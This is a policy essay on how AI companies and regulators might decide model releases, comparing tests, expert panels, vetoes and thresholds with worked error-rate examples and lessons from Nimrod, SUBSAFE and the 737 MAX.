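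The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

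BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had prepared the case for the Ministry of Defence. Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. When BAE presented the case as finished, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, and its customer did not realise this. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

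The requirement to list hazards had worked to some extent. The list included the compartment where the fire probably started, but the assessors rated a fuel leak there as improbable, even though leaks elsewhere in the fleet were common. The people who wrote, reviewed and accepted the case should have used their judgement to investigate the aircraft, with the list as a starting point, but each relied on someone else to have thought about it.

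Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who know the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would look for danger. A rule that the Ministry would not accept any case with unclassified hazards could also have helped, because anyone could have checked whether BAE had met it. But BAE might then have classified the remaining hazards just as carelessly.

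### Leveson and the defenders of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks poor work is only part of the problem. In a 2011 paper, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also complained that nobody had produced good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

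Leveson's recommendation that engineers search for danger is compatible with the lesson of Challenger. NASA's mistake was to launch because the engineers could not prove that the launch was dangerous. Engineers can search for danger while the operator still has to provide positive evidence of safety before going ahead.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which Leveson has praised, works this way. It aims to keep submarines watertight and able to surface, and the Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. For critical parts, the programme requires "objective quality evidence", meaning facts verifiable from observations, measurements or tests. An engineer's opinion that a weld is sound cannot replace the inspection record. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat in the 48 years before the programme and has lost one since, the Scorpion, which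 was not SUBSAFE-certified. Submarine design improved over the same period, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. It is also easier to specify the evidence needed for a weld than for an AI model's behaviour.

Defenders of safety cases accept much of the criticism. Habli and colleagues concede that the method can become a bureaucratic exercise, as it did with the Nimrod aircraft, and that industries adopted it because it seemed sensible, without conclusive proof that it worked. They reply that its main value is in making people think continually and openly about safety, which the document only records. That is a reasonable description of a good safety case, but it makes the method hard to test, because every accident can then be blamed on people's attitudes instead of the method.

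Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, defend them on more practical grounds in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), as a way for other people to challenge an argument before anyone relies on it. Their newer version of the method requires engineers to address biased judgement explicitly and to state how confident they are in each claim. This answers Leveson's worry about one-sided arguments only if the challengers are independent and actually read the case, which QinetiQ did not do.

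The record of modern aircraft suggests that such challenges matter most early in the process, when people have to imagine what could go wrong and decide what the safety requirements should be. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident has come from a failure to check that a system met its requirements. Engineers do these checks mostly by reviewing code and running tests, which is slow and expensive but well understood. The accidents come from the earlier stage. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the designers failed to deal properly with the danger that a single faulty sensor could make the software push the nose down.

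The fixed procedures cover the easier part of the work, so this does not show that they are better than judgement. With AI, both parts are hard, because engineers can't check a trained model the way they check an autopilot and, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the settings in which people will use it.

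## How can thresholds and judgement be combined, and at what cost?

A new drug must pass its trials and satisfy the FDA's reviewers. An AI company could likewise release only models that pass a test and win an expert panel's approval. It could also treat either one as enough, use the test only to decide which models need a closer look, or release a model with mixed results to only a few customers. These designs lead to different mistakes, even if the test and the panel stay the same.

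To compare them, suppose that every model is either safe enough for general release or unsafe. The company's test passes 20 per cent of unsafe models and fails 10 per cent of safe ones. Its panel approves 20 per cent of unsafe models and turns down 15 per cent of safe ones. Suppose also, for now, that their errors are independent, so an unsafe model that has fooled the test is no more likely than any other to fool the panel. (The figures are invented, because no company knows how often its test and its experts are wrong.)

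### Requiring both or accepting either

If a model must both pass the test and get the panel's approval, the company releases 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of unsafe models and 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5 per cent of safe ones. If either is enough, the company stops an unsafe model only when the test and the panel both catch it. This happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the time, so 36 per cent of unsafe models are released. The company holds back a safe model only when both wrongly reject it, which happens 0.1 × 0.15 = 1.5 per cent of the time.

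| What release requires | Unsafe models released | Safe models released |
|---|---|---|
| The test alone | 20% | 90% |
| The panel alone | 20% | 85% |
| Both | 4% | 76.5% |
| Either | 36% | 98.5% |

Requiring both a passed test and a favourable judgement is a negative rule of proof, since a failed test forbids release but a pass does not compel it. Whether this is worth the extra wrong refusals depends on how many models are unsafe and how much harm they do. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 models are unsafe. Requiring both then releases about 757 safe models and 0.4 unsafe ones, so about 1 in 1,900 released models is unsafe. That is within the earlier limit of 1 in 1,000, which applied when the loss from a wrong release was 999 times the gain from a right one. About 1 in 450 released models would be unsafe if the company relied on the test alone, and about 1 in 270 if it required only one of the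 two. However, requiring both holds back 233 safe models, compared with 99 for the test alone.

A company can word this requirement to say either that a model that passes the test is released only if the panel approves it, or that it is released unless the panel blocks it. If the panel always reaches a decision, the results are the same. But suppose it can't agree about 20 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, which the table counts as turned down. If the panel can only block, these models are released. Wrong releases double to 8 per cent, and the share of safe models released rises to 85.5 per cent. The wording therefore determines who has the burden of proof when the experts are unsure, which will happen often if the models are new.

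### A threshold that triggers a closer look

Under a third design, a model that passes the test is released, and one that fails gets a deeper review. If the same panel does the review, this is the "either" design with less work for the panel. If the company spends months on each review, the results may be better. Say such a review clears 5 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones. The company then releases 24 per cent of unsafe models and 99 per cent of safe ones. Even perfect reviewers could not get the share of unsafe models released below 20 per cent, because they never see the unsafe models that passed the test.

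The trigger therefore has to be much more cautious than an ordinary pass mark. If the company makes its test so strict that only 2 per cent of unsafe models and half of safe ones pass, the share of unsafe models released falls to about 7 per cent, while 95 per cent of safe models are still released. But the reviewers then have to examine about 505 models in every 1,000 instead of 107. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds follow the same logic, as they should go off before a model reaches a dangerous level. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could similarly use computing power to pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, because it is easy to know early, though it is a poor measure of risk.

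A trigger can also lead directly to a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four versions of this, from voluntary pauses under public pressure to a legal duty to run tests and pause if the tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and all the developers pause if any model fails.

False alarms would be a serious problem for that version. If six developers each submit a safe model and the test fails 10 per cent of safe models, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one fails and everyone stops unnecessarily. Requiring a second, independent test to confirm the failure cuts this to about 6 per cent, but it also reduces the share of unsafe models caught from 80 to 64 per cent. A short pause until experts have reviewed the failure would avoid most of this trade-off. Agreements between competitors to hold back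 products may also break antitrust law, which the paper names as an obstacle.

### Limited release on partial evidence

In the running example, 22 per cent of safe models and 32 per cent of unsafe ones satisfy either the test or the panel but not both. Out of 1,000 models, that is about 218 safe and 3.2 unsafe ones, or 1 unsafe model in 69, which is far too many for a general release. But in the earlier example, limiting a model to vetted hospitals raised the acceptable share of unsafe models to about 1 in 11, because it reduced the possible loss much more than the gain. The company could therefore offer all the models that satisfied only one check to such customers and recover some of the benefit lost under the strict rule.

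The calculation assumes that the limits hold. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how safety engineers define a region of operation in which a system stays safe, such as a range of pressures and temperatures in a nuclear plant, and add a separate device to keep the system inside it. The engineers can accept weak evidence about the main system if they have strong evidence about this guard. For an AI model, the guard might be a classifier that blocks every request outside hospital work. If the company has tested the classifier no better than the model, it has only weak evidence that the limits will hold.

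The company should also require new evidence before it moves a model up to general release. Suppose it puts these 221 models through a further check that is as accurate as the original test and whose errors are independent of that test's. About 1 in 310 of the models that pass would still be unsafe. After a second such check, the figure would be about 1 in 1,400, which is within the limit. Six months without an incident would count as such a check only if an unsafe model would probably have caused an incident in that time and the company would have noticed it.

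### When the panel leans on the test

The low rate of wrong releases depends on the panel's errors being independent of the test's, which is unlikely if the panel has seen the test score. Experts who know that a model has passed may look less hard for danger, or read an ambiguous answer in its favour. They may also share the test designers' mistaken assumptions about how an attack would work.

Suppose the panel approves 60 per cent of the unsafe models that passed the test. Requiring both the test and the panel's approval would then release 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent of unsafe models, three times as many as before. With everything else unchanged, about 1 in 630 released models would be unsafe, which is over the limit. A survey of the panel's work might not reveal the problem. If the panel approves only 10 per cent of the unsafe models that failed the test, it still approves just 20 per cent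 of unsafe models overall. The company would see two reasonably good checks and not know that they tended to fail on the same models.

Developers can also train their models to do well on the test. Suppose they do this until it passes half of all unsafe models. The table shows the share of unsafe models released in each case:

| What release requires | Independent errors | Panel leans on the test | Developers train to the test | Both problems |
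|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test alone | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| The panel alone | 20% | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Both | 4% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| Either | 36% | 28% | 60% | 55% |

An independent panel stops four in five of the extra unsafe models that a corrupted test lets through. A panel that relies on the test stops only two in five, because training aimed at the test also corrupts the experts' judgement. (The "either" rule does slightly better when the panel relies on the test, because more of the models the panel wrongly passes would have been released anyway.) With a corrupted test, about 1 in 760 released models would be unsafe even if the panel were independent, so the company would need a new test or a further check.

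Some of the leaning is easy to prevent. The panel can read the red-teamers' reports and the model's answers first, write down its verdict, and only then see the score. It would have to explain any later change to the verdict in writing. The company can also keep the people who design the test off the panel. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers of critical systems require more independence between builders and checkers as the possible harm grows. No arrangement will make the two groups' errors fully independent, because both groups learned from the same research and may have missed the same danger.

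An evaluator can keep a second set of tasks secret to find out whether developers are training models specifically for the public tasks. If models score 80 on the public tasks and 60 on equally hard secret ones, the public score has lost much of its value as a measure of ability. This works only until the secret tasks leak, so the evaluator has to keep writing new ones.

### When is a rule worth writing?

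All these designs need a test with a pass mark, and somebody has to decide whether to invest in one. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow analysed a similar choice in law. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what is too fast. A ban on "excessive speed" is a standard, because a court decides after the driver has acted. A good rule costs more to write, but a standard costs more each time a court applies it or a driver tries to predict how a court will rule. Rules therefore cost less overall when many similar cases will arise, and standards cost less when cases are rare or differ widely.

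Suppose a biology test takes 600 days of staff time to design and validate, and five days to apply to each model. Judging a model without the test takes 65 days. The test saves 60 days per model, so it takes ten models to recover the 600 days. If models saturate the test after four models, the company has lost 360 days.

One company releases only a few frontier models a year, so it may never apply the same test to ten of them. An industry body or regulator that writes one test for six companies could reach ten within a year, which is an economic argument for shared rules. Whether the knowledge behind a rule stays valid matters as much as how often the rule is used. This favours rules about procedure, such as asking every surveyed employee the same follow-up questions.

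Staff time is a minor concern when a mistake could kill thousands of people. A rule applies to many decisions, so it can be worth thinking much harder about it than about any single case. But a mistake in the rule recurs in every case until someone notices it.

Judgements in individual cases can lead to a rule. Courts that apply a standard build up precedents, and German courts eventually turned their decisions about drunk drivers into a fixed blood-alcohol limit. A release panel that writes down its reasons could do the same. If it has turned down every model that helped novices past a particular laboratory step, the company can make it a rule not to release such models, which leaves the panel more time for harder questions.

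### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose a process in which a company or regulator uses most of its judgement when writing the rule. It first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the ways a model could lead to harm and works out how capable a model would have to be to exceed that risk. This level becomes the capability threshold. The company compares each new model's abilities with the threshold, so it doesn't have to estimate the risk from scratch.

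The biological example from the start can illustrate this. The risk threshold is an extra 1 in 1,000 a year, and analysts expect ten attempts by novices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model. If p is the chance with the model, the limit is

10 × (p − 1/10,000) = 1/1,000

so p is 2 in 10,000. The capability threshold is therefore a model that doubles a novice's chance of success. If the company can keep three in four attackers away from the model, only 2.5 attempts get its help, and p can rise to 5 in 10,000. The calculation produces a capability threshold for each set of safeguards, which makes it easier to see what a safeguard is worth.

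The threshold still depends on guesses, including the number of attackers. If 40 novices make an attempt each year instead of ten, the threshold without screening falls from 2 to 1.25 in 10,000, and a model that raises a novice's chances by only a quarter is already too dangerous. A company that wants a generous threshold can assume there will be few attackers, and Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates.

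They reply that a risk threshold should inform the capability threshold without determining it, and that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Timing also helps, because analysts can publicly debate the number of attackers months before anyone knows which model will be held back as a result. They can also recalculate when the facts change. If they do, this partly answers Ziosi and colleagues' complaint that capability thresholds ignore the outside world.

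### Confidence as a number

A second group of proposals would keep holistic judgement but have reviewers state their conclusion as a number. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety cases to include an explicit statement of confidence, and Lee and colleagues offer a reusable pattern for safety cases that end by comparing the remaining risk with a threshold. A company could combine these ideas by releasing a model only if every reviewer is at least 99.9 per cent confident that it is safe.

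If reviewers stated their confidence in numbers, they would expose disagreements that a phrase such as "very low" can hide. But once a number becomes a pass mark, reviewers who favour release can write whatever number meets it. Few people can tell the difference between being 99 and 99.9 per cent sure, and nobody can check how well reviewers have predicted catastrophes in the past. Bloomfield and Rushby add that critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday systems do, and that everyday methods of checking cannot simply be scaled up to provide it. A reviewer who claims to be 99.9 per cent sure after only a few weeks of red-teaming is reporting a feeling, because so little testing cannot support that figure.

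These objections are strong against using a high number to justify release, but much weaker against using a low number to prevent it. A reviewer who says 95 per cent under pressure to say 99.9 gives the company useful information. Reviewers can also make forecasts that the company can soon check, such as how many hours outside red-teamers will need to get past a safeguard. If the safeguards that someone calls 99 per cent secure fail one time in ten, the company knows how much to discount that person's confidence in the rest of the case.

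### Amodei's plan for outside testing

In November 2026 Amodei proposed taking part of the decision away from the companies. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes the main provisions. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's commercial release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Its decisions would have to follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Companies would also have to report serious incidents, accept embedded evaluators, and assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally.

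This is a one-way override held by an outsider. Under the plan, the government could stop a model that the company wanted to release, but could not release one that the company had held back. If an agency were as accurate as the panel in the running example and made independent errors, its veto would cut wrong releases from 4 to 0.8 per cent, but would also cut the share of safe models released from 76.5 to 65 per cent. An agency that relied on the company's own evidence would reduce wrong releases by less, which is a good reason for the plan to require separate tests.

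The plan fixes the procedure but leaves "unacceptable" to judgement, which, in Kaplow's terms, suits a small number of unfamiliar cases. However, two of its features are closer to rules. According to the technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei would have a qualified agency block models that reach capability thresholds without safety and security to match. He prefers this to a limit on computing power because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks the combined powers come close to a licence to train.

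The other feature is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested length as 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Anyone can check whether 60 days have passed, and that check will still work however much AI improves. But somebody still has to judge which models are capable enough for the wait to apply, and a wait helps only if people use it to look for problems.

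David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially with a single family of models, but that these costs are too high for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen reply on behalf of safety advocates that small models carry risks too, particularly those people can download and strip of their safeguards.

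Both points have some force, and Kaplow's analysis suggests a way to address them. Thousands of small models resemble one another, so a cheap fixed test would suit them, and most would pass. The expensive review makes sense for the few frontier models, whose developers can afford it. Amodei's testing requirement applies to frontier models, so the objection mostly depends on how lawmakers define "frontier" and whether they update the definition as small models improve.

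In September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, and that bank supervision, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, works only because serious government penalties back it. The legal power to block proposed in the November plan addresses much of this criticism. But a leading AI company might still write rules that suit itself, so lawmakers should treat the plan as a proposal from an interested party.

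Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", which implies that a law modelled on them would be too weak. Amodei partly answers this by arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz agrees with both points. Continued liability extends the negative rule of proof beyond the release decision, because a company that has passed every required test still has a reason to act on its own doubts.

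A government veto also creates a risk of wrong refusals, because an agency is far more likely to face an inquiry for approving a dangerous model than for blocking a useful one. The agency could also use the veto against a company that had annoyed the president. A duty to give reasons and a right of appeal would help with both problems, though neither would make the agency's experts more accurate.

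### Who may override, and in which direction

Suppose a company lets its panel overrule the test. In the running example, with 10 unsafe models in every 1,000, the effects depend heavily on the direction:

| Power given to the panel | Unsafe models | Safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking models that passed the test | Stops 1.6 | Holds back 134 |
| Releasing models that failed the test | Releases 1.6 | Releases 84 |

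Blocking holds back about 84 safe models for each unsafe one stopped, so it is worthwhile if releasing an unsafe model does more than 84 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. Releasing failed models frees about 53 safe ones for each unsafe one, so it is worthwhile only if the harm is less than 53 times the good. When a release could cause a catastrophe, experts should therefore have the power to block models but not to release failed ones, even if they are equally accurate in both roles. The bail judges whose overrides of an algorithm mostly made matters worse are a further reason for caution, although many of them overrode it to be stricter.

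If a model scores badly because of a fault in the test, the panel should be able to void the result and order a new test, as long as it looks for faults just as hard when models pass. It should not be able to substitute its own judgement for the test result. A model that fails a sound test can still qualify for a limited release, on the terms described above. An emergency might justify a further exception. For example, if hospitals are under cyberattack and a blocked model can find the flaw being exploited, an outside authority could allow named defenders to use it for two weeks. The permission should end automatically so that exceptions don't become routine, as NASA's repeated waivers did.

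The people who can block a release should not report to those who will gain from it, and they should probably decide by majority vote. If any one of three independent experts, each as accurate as the panel, could block a model, they would turn down 39 per cent of safe models. A majority vote would turn down only 6 per cent of safe models and approve about 10 per cent of unsafe ones, both lower than the rates for one panel. Combined with the test, a majority vote would release 2 per cent of unsafe models and 85 per cent of safe ones. These figures again assume independent errors, so the three should write down their views before they talk to each other.

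Deciders should give written reasons for every decision, whether or not it follows the test result. If only blocking a model requires an explanation, approving it becomes easier. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the reasons could include what the deciders do not understand, which simplifications the safety argument makes, and why each is true enough for this decision. For example, "attackers work alone" might be accurate enough for releasing a model to hospitals but not for publishing its weights. Barrett and colleagues also treat a decider's unease as a prompt to look for flaws in the argument. A panel member who feels uneasy but can't say why should therefore get time to investigate, and the panel should record the unease even if the investigation finds nothing.

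Someone should also keep count of the overrides. If the company later gives blocked models a limited release and nearly all prove harmless, the panel is too strict or the test was already good enough.

### Changing a threshold

A company needs to be able to change its thresholds, but not while a model is waiting for a decision. It can schedule reviews in advance and judge each model by the threshold in force when testing began. As an exception, a stricter threshold could apply at once, because the company should act on new evidence of danger without delay. A looser one would apply only to models the company has not yet tested. If the old threshold was too strict, this would hold back some harmless models for a few months, but a limited release would reduce the harm from the delay.

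The company should also apply the old and new thresholds to the same past models and publish both results. If the new threshold would have cleared three models that the old one stopped, outsiders can ask what the company has learned about those models.

Some thresholds become less strict even though their wording stays the same. Many developers measure the risk that a model adds to a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that the total can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose each new model may add up to 1 in 1,000 a year to the risk from the previous one. Five successive models could each add 0.8 in 1,000 and pass, while the total rose by 4 in 1,000. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require the new system to add no risk. An AI company can avoid the problem by measuring every model against a baseline from the same fixed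 year.

Finally, each threshold should have an expiry date, so that a saturated test does not stay in force because nobody replaced it. If the decision then passed to the panel, a company that dislikes a threshold could wait for it to expire. Allowing new models only a limited release until the company adopts a new threshold would instead give the people who want to launch a reason to want a working test.
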